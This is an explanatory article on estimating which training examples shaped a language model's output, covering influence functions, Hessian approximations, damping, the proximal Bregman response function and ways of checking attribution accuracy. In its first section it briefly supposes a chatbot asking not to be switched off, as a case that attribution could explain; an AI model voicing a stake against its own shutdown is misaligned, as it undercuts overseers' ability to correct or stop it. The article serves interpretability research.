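# Estimating which training examples shaped a language model's output: Hessian-based and gradient-similarity methods, and the layers they use

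## What training-data influence means and how it is calculated

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Training-data attribution tries to explain one of the model's outputs by scoring the training examples that contributed to it. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, produce these scores by estimating how the output would change if the model were retrained with one example added or removed. Researchers can use the scores to find mislabelled data and to study how models generalise. For example, if a chatbot asks not to be switched off, the text may be a near-copy of something in its training data or may draw on something more general, and the most influential examples are evidence of which is the case.

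The output being studied, a prompt together with its completion, is called the *query*. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) includes a query with the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". One influential training sequence for a model with 52 billion parameters was a passage about Washington's Thanksgiving proclamation of 1789. The passage's *influence score* is an estimate of how much less probable "George Washington" would be if the training data had lacked that passage.

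The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. This takes a full training run for every example, which is impractical for a large model. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians working on much smaller problems (one 1980 paper had 24 data points and ten parameters) found that they could use calculus to estimate the effect without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the method to deep learning, but for some years it was used only on fairly small networks. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the largest models it had been applied to before then had hundreds of millions of parameters.

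Estimating how the output would change if one training example were removed misses the effects of groups of examples, however accurate the calculation. If ten thousand pages name the first president, deleting one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they are the reason the model names him correctly. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the objections to the one-example counterfactual, along with its sensitivity to the randomness of retraining.

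### Parameters, loss and layers

A model's *parameters*, written $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The *loss* on a training sequence $z$ adds up how poor those predictions were:

$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

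The loss $L(z_i,\theta)$ is small when the model gives high probability to the actual next tokens in training example $z_i$. Training searches for parameters $\theta$ with a small average loss over all $N$ examples, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$.

The *gradient* $\nabla L$ is the list of derivatives of the loss, one with respect to each model parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

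In a transformer, the standard design for language models, most parameters are in a stack of identical blocks, each with two kinds of layer. An *attention layer* moves information between tokens. Its query and key matrices determine how much weight each token gives to the tokens before it, and its value and output matrices determine what information is passed along. (The query matrix is unrelated to the query of an attribution.) *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the layer as several attention heads working in parallel, whose summed output goes back into the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result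 by a second matrix. MLP layers hold most of the parameters. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) counts $8d^2$ per layer, where $d$ is the length of a token's vector, while the four attention matrices of the classic design have $4d^2$.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point, and the *Hessian*, $H$, gives its curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, with one row and one column for each parameter. Its entries measure how each component of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. A large positive eigenvalue means a steep-sided valley, where a small step raises the loss a lot. An eigenvalue near zero means flat ground. A negative eigenvalue means the surface bends downward, as it does across the top of a ridge.

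### Deriving the influence formula

The derivation starts by giving one training example $z_m$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the example from the training set. Finding the best parameters in either case would require retraining. Influence functions instead measure how fast the best parameters change with $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$, which is easier to calculate.

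At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$ the new best parameters satisfy the stationarity condition

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Because the left side is zero for every small $\epsilon$, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. The first term changes only because the parameters move, and that contributes $H$ times the speed at which they move. The second term changes both through the factor $\epsilon$ and through the parameters, but the part that comes through the parameters still carries a factor of $\epsilon$ and disappears at zero weight. This leaves

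$$H \,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$$

The last step goes from the parameters to the query. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability that the model gives to the query's completion after its prompt. By the chain rule, the rate at which $f$ changes is the gradient of $f$ multiplied by the rate at which the parameters change:

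$$\mathcal{I}(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_m$$

In the second form, $g_m$ is the gradient of the training example and $g_q$ is the gradient of the query's loss. That loss is $-f$, so $g_q$ absorbs the minus sign. Multiplying $\mathcal{I}$ by $1/N$ gives the predicted change in log-probability from adding one more copy of the example. This factor is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

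From here on, a positive influence score means that the example makes the completion more likely, and a negative score means less likely. Sign conventions differ between papers. Koh and Liang measure how extra weight on an example changes the loss on a test point, so helpful examples have negative scores. Sindlinger and colleagues measure how much the query's loss rises when an example is removed, so helpful examples have positive scores. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a positive score likewise predicts that more weight on the example raises the target.

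A made-up model with two parameters shows what the inverse Hessian does. Suppose the curvature is 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (10, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). A plain dot product with the query gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. The influence formula first divides each component by its curvature, so A scores 0.1 and B scores 1. Example A has the larger gradient, but it lies along a direction in which moving the parameters would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points.

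They also showed the difference on real data, with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set appeared to help the classifier on a test image of a 7. This was an artefact of pixel values never being negative, which gives any two images a non-negative dot product. With the inverse Hessian, many of the training 7s turned out to hurt the prediction on that test image.

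### Why the formula fails for a language model

The derivation assumes that we can compute and invert the Hessian matrix and that the parameters are at a single, well-defined minimum, but neither assumption holds for a language model.

The Hessian's size makes it hard to use directly. A model with a hundred million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, which take up about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. At 52 billion parameters, the number of entries is $2.7 \times 10^{21}$. Inverting the matrix is even harder than storing it, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

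Developers also don't train language models to a minimum. They stop earlier, to save money or avoid overfitting, while the gradient of the average loss is still nonzero. The stationarity condition is then false even at $\epsilon = 0$, so the rest of the derivation doesn't follow. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that early stopping also makes the counterfactual harder to interpret. If one removes an example from such a model's data and trains to a minimum, much of the change in the parameters comes from the extra training rather than from the missing example.

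Another problem is that $H^{-1}$ does not exist when the loss has flat directions. A network with more parameters than its data can determine has many equally good solutions, and moving between them does not change the loss. The curvature along such a direction is zero, which makes the Hessian singular. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) computed the exact Hessian of a small network after training on 1,000 handwritten digits and found it "extremely singular", and more so in wider networks.

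Negative curvature is a worse problem than flatness because the formula still returns a number. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, dividing by the curvature reverses the sign, so the formula predicts that giving an example extra weight makes the model worse at that example. It is less clear how much negative curvature trained networks have. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found negative eigenvalues in small networks long after the loss had levelled off, but they were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found extremely large negative eigenvalues.

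The two results may not conflict. The second was measured on 64-token passages from Wikipedia, not on OpenAI's training data for the model, which is not public. There is no reason to expect a model to be near a minimum of the loss on a different sample. Granziol and Juarev treat the plot as only indicative, and it rests on ten steps of an iterative method. Still, it does not support the hope that negative curvature disappears in large models.

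### The Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping

The usual repair replaces the Hessian with a matrix that cannot have negative curvature, and then lifts the flat directions off zero.

The replacement comes from splitting the Hessian in two. The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, $u$, which are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Applying the chain rule twice gives, in the notation of Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*,

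$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{J}_i^\top H^{(u)}_i \mathbf{J}_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k [g_i]_k \nabla^2_\theta u_{i,k}}_{R}$$

$\mathbf{J}_i$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $g_i$ and $H^{(u)}_i$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first term, $G$, is the *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, which is what the Hessian would be if the outputs were a linear function of the parameters. The second term, $R$, contains the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters.

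The curvature of $G$ along any direction $v$ is an average of terms $(\mathbf{J}_i v)^\top H^{(u)}_i (\mathbf{J}_i v)$. The language-modelling loss is convex in the outputs, so every term, and therefore the average, is nonnegative, and all the negative curvature comes from $R$.

Dropping $R$ does no harm when $R$ is close to zero, and Hong and colleagues describe conditions under which this holds. One is that the model predicts its training data almost perfectly, because then every $g_i$ is near zero. Another is that the network is very wide relative to the complexity of its data and behaves almost linearly throughout training. The first condition describes pretrained language models poorly, because even a good model cannot predict every token of ordinary text, so the slopes $g_i$ stay well away from zero. Hong and colleagues also warn that researchers came to prefer $G$ while working on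 optimisation, where numerical stability matters a great deal, and that $R$ may carry information needed to estimate influence. The negative eigenvalues in the 2017 experiments were small, which suggests that dropping $R$ discards little information, at least for small networks.

$G$ can still be singular. *Damping* deals with that by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so that a perfectly flat direction gets curvature $\lambda$ in place of zero. With both repairs the influence score becomes

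$$\mathcal{I}(z_m) = g_q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_m$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and all the gradients come from the parameters at which training actually stopped.

Bae and colleagues note that damping is equivalent to penalising the squared distance between the new parameters and the old ones, so the damped formula describes a model that adjusts to the extra example while staying close to its old parameters. Together, the repairs change what the score estimates, from the result of retraining to a more local quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The size of $\lambda$ also affects the ranking. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue of $G$, the damped matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and the score ranks examples much as a plain dot product of two gradients would.

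Koh and Liang had already tried damping on a network that did not meet the assumptions. They trained a small image classifier for 500,000 steps without reaching convergence, found that its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, and added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian itself. For the 100 most influential training points, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes they measured after removing each point and training further. This 2017 result was encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

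### Two separate costs

With the formula repaired, the expense remains, and it has two parts that need different remedies.

The *inverse-Hessian-vector product*, $(G+\lambda I)^{-1} g_q$, is the inverse matrix multiplied by the query's gradient $g_q$. The calculation needs only this product, not the inverse matrix itself. Applying the inverse to the query's gradient takes one such product per query, rather than one per training example if it were applied to every training gradient. The influence of each training example is then a dot product with its gradient, which takes little compute.

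Even one inverse-Hessian-vector product takes a lot of compute with the traditional method, an iterative solver that repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian. A single multiplication is now feasible for large models. Granziol and Juarev's method takes about as much compute as two gradient computations, and on a model with 32 billion parameters it took 5.2 seconds for a batch of 72 sequences on sixteen processors. But a solver often needs thousands of these multiplications for one query. Grosse and colleagues avoided the solver by fitting EK-FAC, an approximation of $G$ that is easy to invert.

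The other computational burden is calculating a gradient for every training example to be scored. Searching a whole pretraining corpus this way would cost as much as pretraining did, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a naive implementation would repeat the search for each query. Saving the gradients does not help much, because each is as large as the set of parameters it covers, and Grosse and colleagues found that loading them from disk was slower than recomputing them. Making the Hessian faster to compute does not reduce this work. *LoRIF* (2026) still treats storing or recomputing training gradients as a separate bottleneck.

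Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the computation. One, *keyword filtering*, uses TF-IDF, a search-engine score that counts the tokens a document shares with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. They kept the 10,000 best matches for each query and computed gradients only for those. This greatly reduces the computation but introduces a large bias, because it excludes training passages that express the same idea in other words, which are often the most interesting ones. If two queries have different influential examples, the filter may be the only reason.

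*Query batching* keeps all the candidates and shares the work between queries. A training example's gradient does not depend on the query, so one pass over the data can serve hundreds of queries, provided that all the query vectors fit in memory at once. To make them fit, Grosse and colleagues multiplied each one by the inverse Hessian and stored the result as a set of low-rank matrices. A 4,096 by 16,384 matrix has 67 million entries, while its rank-32 approximation needs about 655,000 numbers, roughly a hundredth as many. On their 52-billion-parameter model, the compressed vectors gave almost the same scores as the full ones.

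Sindlinger and colleagues later got less reassuring results when they compared rank-32 query batching with two other ways of applying the same kind of curvature estimate, both of which shrink the training gradients by random projection. The two projection methods ranked candidate sentences in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.97, but their correlations with query batching were only 0.20 to 0.75. The test does not show which rankings were more accurate, and it used just 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical phenomenon. Each score was also the difference between the influence on a correct sentence and the influence on an almost identical incorrect one, and this subtraction may well magnify compression errors that would hardly matter in a raw score. At retrieving relevant sentences, query batching was at most six percentage points behind the best alternative.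 It is safer to conclude that low-rank compression preserves broad patterns of influence, but that fine distinctions between similar queries need a separate check.

### Simplifying the Hessian and leaving out layers

Filtering and batching change which gradients somebody has to compute, and leave the formula alone. Two further shortcuts change the formula.

The first is to simplify the Hessian or drop it. A common simplification treats the layers as if they did not interact, so that $G$ splits into one block per layer and each block can be inverted separately. Dropping the Hessian means replacing it with the identity matrix. The score is then the *gradient dot product* $g_q^\top g_m$, the simplest form of gradient similarity, and the inverse-Hessian-vector product no longer has to be computed. In the two-parameter example above, the gradient dot product ranked A ahead of B.

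The second is to use only some of the layers. Once the layers have separate blocks, the influence score is a sum with one term for each layer $\ell$,

$$\mathcal{I}(z_m) = \sum_{\ell} g_{q,\ell}^\top (G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} g_{m,\ell}$$

and leaving out a layer just means leaving out its term. Grosse and colleagues kept only the MLP layers. Their reasons were that these hold most of the parameters and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there, and they accepted that they were probably missing some influence that runs through attention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also fits its curvature estimate on MLP layers, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues include the attention matrices and leave out the token embeddings and the final output layer. Each choice alters the counterfactual a little, because a layer without a term in the sum is a layer whose parameters stay frozen while the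 others adjust to the new example.

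## How an influence estimate is checked for accuracy

Checking an influence score requires a reference value, which some studies get by retraining the model. Others solve a smaller optimisation problem near the trained parameters, check only the arithmetic, or test whether the scores help with a practical task. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the reference each study chose. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) says a major lesson of recent work is to separate the quantity being estimated from the method of approximating it.

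### Ranks and sizes

Most checks end by correlating influence scores with reference values. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs fit a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same after replacing each value with its rank.

Suppose the true effects of five examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a method estimates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The method ranks the examples correctly, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.72. The Pearson correlation can also be the higher of the two. If the true effects are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 and the estimates are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100, the Spearman correlation is 0, but the single large value raises the Pearson correlation to 0.999.

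Neither measure changes if every estimate is ten times too large, so a method can rank examples perfectly and still be useless for predicting how much a probability would change. Hong and colleagues note that earlier work on deleting groups of examples found high rank correlations but possibly large absolute errors. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, argue that Spearman correlation is often the better choice because most interpretability work needs examples to be ranked correctly by importance.

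### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is leave-one-out retraining, which requires at least one training run per deleted example. Koh and Liang use less compute by continuing training from the already trained parameters.

Both versions are noisy because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Suppose, for illustration, that a query's log-probability varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the true effects of single examples have a standard deviation of 0.0005. Even perfectly accurate estimates of those effects would then have a correlation of about 0.01 with the results of one retraining per example. Averaging 10,000 retrainings per example would raise the correlation only to 0.71.

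Continuing from the trained parameters avoids the random start, but the extra training itself can change the loss. Basu and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, with two extra passes through the data after each deletion, and found correlations below 0.15 with the influence estimates. When they gave the original model two extra passes without deleting anything, its loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of deleting one of 1.2 million training images.

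A high correlation with leave-one-out retraining is strong evidence that a method predicts the effect of deleting an example. A low correlation may mean that the method is inaccurate or that the retraining results are mostly noise.

### The claim that influence functions are fragile

Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with leave-one-out values for progressively larger image classifiers. They computed each leave-one-out value by removing the example and continuing training from the already trained parameters. On handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation was 0.87 for a network with about 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. These figures cover only the 40 most influential training examples for one test image. Even for the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

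"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" tested influence estimates on a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. When the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, it fell to 0.51. Because the Hessian was exact, approximating it could not have caused the drop. The paper concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile in general.

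Several researchers have replied that the problem lies in the reference against which influence estimates are checked. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano and colleagues argue that continuing to train an already trained network is not valid for most applications of deep learning. Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts. Three are differences between the quantities being compared: damping, the extra training that an unfinished model receives, and the starting point. The starting point differs because retraining begins from the initial parameters, while the influence formula describes changes near the trained ones.

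The other two parts are errors, one from the formula's straight-line extrapolation and one from the solver's inexact computation of the inverse-Hessian-vector product. In most of the networks tested, these errors were at most a tenth the size of the three differences. For a two-layer language model, the largest part came from unfinished training.

They also compared one set of influence estimates with three references, using image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

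| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the PBRF column is the highest in every row. The results also depend on the type of correlation used. LeNet's Pearson correlation with the PBRF was 0.93, but its Spearman correlation was 0.52. The differences between the two retraining columns also do not fit well with a check by Basu and colleagues, who found that both kinds of retraining gave similar correlations.

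### The proximal Bregman response function

The PBRF replaces the training objective with one that the current parameters already minimise. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and let $u_i(\theta)$ be the network's outputs on training example $i$. The PBRF gives the new parameters when example $z_m$ receives extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i\big(u_i(\theta), u_i(\theta^s)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

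The first term, the output divergence, penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The second is the upweighted loss on $z_m$. The third is the proximity penalty that damping adds.

The output divergence is a *Bregman divergence*, the gap between the loss and its tangent at the old outputs:

$$D_i(u,u^s) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(u^s) - \nabla \ell_i(u^s)^\top (u-u^s)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the outputs. For a language model, the term for the correct token cancels out, and the expression above equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

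This is why the PBRF suits networks whose training stopped early. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. Raising that to 0.9 would reduce the ordinary loss from 0.51 to 0.11, so ordinary retraining would push the probability up even if the data were unchanged. The same increase would raise the output divergence from 0 to 0.31, so the PBRF keeps the probability near 0.6 unless upweighting the example shifts it.

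*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the output divergence and the proximity penalty are never negative and are both zero at the current parameters. Those parameters are thus an exact minimum when $\epsilon = 0$, wherever training stopped. The curvature there is $G + \lambda I$, so the derivation of the influence formula now works and gives the damped Gauss-Newton version. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also notes that the damped formula is an exact influence for the PBRF but only an approximation for retraining.

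Computing the PBRF takes a separate optimisation for every training example tested. Bae and colleagues ran each optimisation for half as many passes through the data as the original training. Grosse and colleagues could not be confident of solving the problem accurately for a language model with 810 million parameters, so they approximated the PBRF with many optimisation steps.

A high correlation with the PBRF shows that a method predicts how the trained model would adjust locally to an example, but not what would have happened if the example had been missing from the start. Grosse and colleagues say they do not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately care about, and they expect influence functions to miss some of these, such as the formation of complex circuits. The PBRF explains the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found, but they were still right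 that, for a neural network, the formula can be a poor guide to the result of retraining.

### Training randomness

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) defend retraining as the target that influence estimates should predict. They treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing an example shifts that distribution. In their view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and estimates should be expected to correlate poorly with its results when the noise is large. In small experiments, they found that common attribution methods could approximate the distribution of leave-one-out models well.

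Looking at the whole distribution of predictions across training runs can also reveal effects that don't show up in the average. In one regression task, removing a certain example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

Under certain assumptions, influence functions provably approximate a training example's effect over a whole training run. One assumption is that training settles at a local minimum. Language model training usually stops earlier, so the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the safer interpretation of influence estimates for these models.

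Randomness affects the estimates as well as the reference. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions and two other gradient-based methods, TRAK and TracIn, vary considerably when the training data are reshuffled. A ranking of training examples from one trained model may therefore partly reflect the randomness of that training run.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) reduces the noise by changing many examples at once. The procedure has four steps:

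1. Draw random subsets of the training data, often 100 subsets that each contain half of the examples.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on the query.
3. Predict each subset's output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many queries.

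Suppose a method gives examples A, B, C and D scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1. For four of the possible subsets, the results might be:

| Subset | Predicted total | Average log-probability after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | −1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 6 | −1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, D | 1 | −1.9 | 3 | 4 |
| C, D | 0 | −1.7 | 4 | 3 |

The method swaps the last two subsets, which gives an LDS of 0.8.

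The made-up noise figures from earlier show why this helps. If the effects of 10,000 training examples simply add up, the totals for random halves would vary by about 0.025. Averaging over 50 seeds would reduce the noise to about 0.007, so a perfect method could reach a correlation of about 0.96. This would take 5,000 training runs in all, whereas leave-one-out retraining would need 10,000 runs per example to reach only 0.71.

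That is still a lot of training. Hong and colleagues retrained about 5,000 models for each setting they tested, using tiny networks and 1,617 images of digits. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, 1,000 times. Pretraining a large model that many times is infeasible.

A high linear datamodeling score (LDS) shows that a method can predict which random subsets of the training data would make the output more or less likely if the model were retrained on them. It doesn't show that the sizes of the predicted effects are right or that the few examples at the top of the ranking are in the right order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that LDS measures only changes in the average output.

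The LDS can also underrate a method that ranks examples well, because one greatly exaggerated score can distort the totals. Wang and colleagues contrast it with *top-k removal*, where the experimenter deletes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model, and checks whether the model's confidence in its prediction falls. This tests the part of the ranking that people usually read, but it requires new training runs for each query.

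### Agreement with an accurate solver

Some checks require no retraining. On a small enough model, conjugate gradient, a slow iterative solver, can compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product almost exactly. Comparing the resulting influence scores with those from a faster method shows how much the faster method's approximation changes the scores.

Hong and colleagues used a related check. They applied an approximate inverse Hessian to a vector, multiplied the result by the true Hessian, and measured how far the product was from the original vector, a difference that would be zero if the inverse were exact.

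These checks measure *solver accuracy*, which is how well a method evaluates the influence formula, rather than *counterfactual accuracy*, which is how well the scores predict the effect of changing the data. A method can have high solver accuracy but low counterfactual accuracy. For the small network that Basu and colleagues trained without weight decay, scores computed with the exact Hessian and a little damping had a correlation of only 0.51 with the results of retraining. Solver accuracy still matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a poor approximation can make influence functions look less reliable than they are.

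### Task tests

The remaining tests check whether examples the experimenter already knows to be relevant receive high scores. In a fact-tracing test, the query is a fact the model can state, and the experimenter counts how often a training passage stating the same fact ranks near the top. In a paraphrase test, the query is a reworded training example, and the original should rank first.

A third test is filtering mislabelled data. Mislabelling is a practical problem because heuristics or non-expert crowd workers often supply the labels, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. The experimenter deliberately corrupts some labels, say 10%, and ranks the examples by estimated influence. If the top tenth of the ranking contains 70% of the corrupted labels, the method does far better than a random ranking, which would put about 10% of them there.

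These tests take little compute because the experimenter knows the right answers in advance and doesn't need to retrain the model. Doing well on them shows that a method is useful for that task, but not that its scores measure influence. A keyword search, for example, can find passages that state a fact without using the model. An accurate method may also give a low score to a passage that states the fact if many others state it too, as in the first-president example. Bae and colleagues also object that such indirect signals make the algorithms hard to improve because they don't give the estimate a well-defined target.

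### Comparing results between studies

The meaning of a correlation of 0.6 depends on the reference used. For the LDS, 0.6 is a good result, since Wang and colleagues often reached about that level by averaging influence scores over several trained models. When the reference is an accurate solver, 0.6 would mean that the shortcut had seriously distorted the formula. When the reference is one leave-one-out run per example, noise could keep even a perfect method below 0.6.

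Studies that use the same reference may still differ in the number of seeds, the damping or the choice of training examples. The choice of examples can change the result. For the small digit classifier, Basu and colleagues found much lower correlations among examples with modest scores than among the most influential ones. The safest comparisons are between methods tested with the same model, examples and reference.

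## Comparing gradients without a Hessian

Many researchers leave the Hessian out of the influence calculation and compare gradients directly. If the gradients of the query and a training example point in similar directions, training on the example should help the model with the query. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) dates the two simplest comparisons, the dot product and the cosine of two gradients, to 2019, when researchers proposed them as faster alternatives to influence functions. Both are still in use. *Influcoder* (2026), for example, uses the cosine because estimates of the inverse-Hessian term can be unstable.

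### The gradient dot product

The gradient dot product multiplies matching components of the two gradients and adds up the results:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{dot}}(z_m) = g_q^\top g_m = \sum_j [g_q]_j\,[g_m]_j$$

Gradient similarity needs the trained parameters, one gradient for the query and one for each training example. Of the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compared, it required by far the least computation, because the other two need an extra pass over the training data to estimate curvature, but it also performed worst. The training gradients still take up a lot of storage. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) puts a single gradient of a 1.2-billion-parameter model at about 4.7 gigabytes, so the gradients of a thousand examples would take up nearly five terabytes.

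Within one weight matrix, the dot product has a simple meaning. A single token's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and an error signal $\delta$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore a product of two similarities:

$$\langle a_q\delta_q^\top,\; a_m\delta_m^\top\rangle = (a_q^\top a_m)(\delta_q^\top \delta_m)$$

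A pair of tokens adds a lot to the score when the layer receives similar inputs for both and similar changes to its output would reduce both losses. The pair also adds a lot when the inputs and the changes are both opposite. The score for two passages is the sum over all pairs made of one token from each.

### What the identity matrix assumes

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix reduces the influence formula $g_q^\top H^{-1} g_m$ to $g_q^\top g_m$. Any positive multiple of the identity gives the same ranking, so this substitution assumes only that the curvature is equal in every direction. The loss surface would then be a round bowl, where a step of a given length from the bottom raises the training loss equally in every direction.

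Removing the output divergence from the PBRF also shows this assumption. Only the proximity penalty then keeps the parameters near their original values, so a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z_m$ moves them by about $-(\epsilon/\lambda)\,g_m$, and the query's log-probability changes by $(\epsilon/\lambda)\,g_q^\top g_m$. The dot product therefore describes a model that can change its predictions on the rest of the training data without penalty, as long as its parameters stay close to where they were.

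Real loss surfaces curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) says that the Hessian of a deep network usually has a few large eigenvalues, while the vast majority are near zero.

### How damping changes the ranking

The choice of method and the amount of damping can each change a ranking, as a less extreme version of the earlier two-parameter example shows. Suppose the curvature is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (2, 0.1) and example B has gradient (0.1, 1).

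The dot product ranks A above B, with 2.1 for A and 1.1 for B. The Hessian-aware score divides each component's contribution by its curvature, which gives 2/100 + 0.1/1 = 0.12 for A and 0.1/100 + 1/1 = 1.001 for B, so B now scores about eight times as high as A.

Damping adds $\lambda$ to both curvatures:

$$\mathcal{I}(A) = \frac{2}{100+\lambda} + \frac{0.1}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \mathcal{I}(B) = \frac{0.1}{100+\lambda} + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

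| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.001 | B |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.092 | B |
| 88.1 | 0.0118 | 0.0118 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0011 | A |

A overtakes B once $\lambda$ is above about 88, because $1.9/(100+\lambda)$ then exceeds $0.9/(1+\lambda)$. At that point the damped curvatures are about 188 and 89, a ratio of roughly two instead of a hundred. As $\lambda$ grows further, the ratio approaches one and the ranking becomes that of the dot product, a limit *Steering by Influence* also notes. A researcher can therefore spend compute on a Hessian approximation, damp it heavily, and get roughly the ranking a plain dot product would have given.

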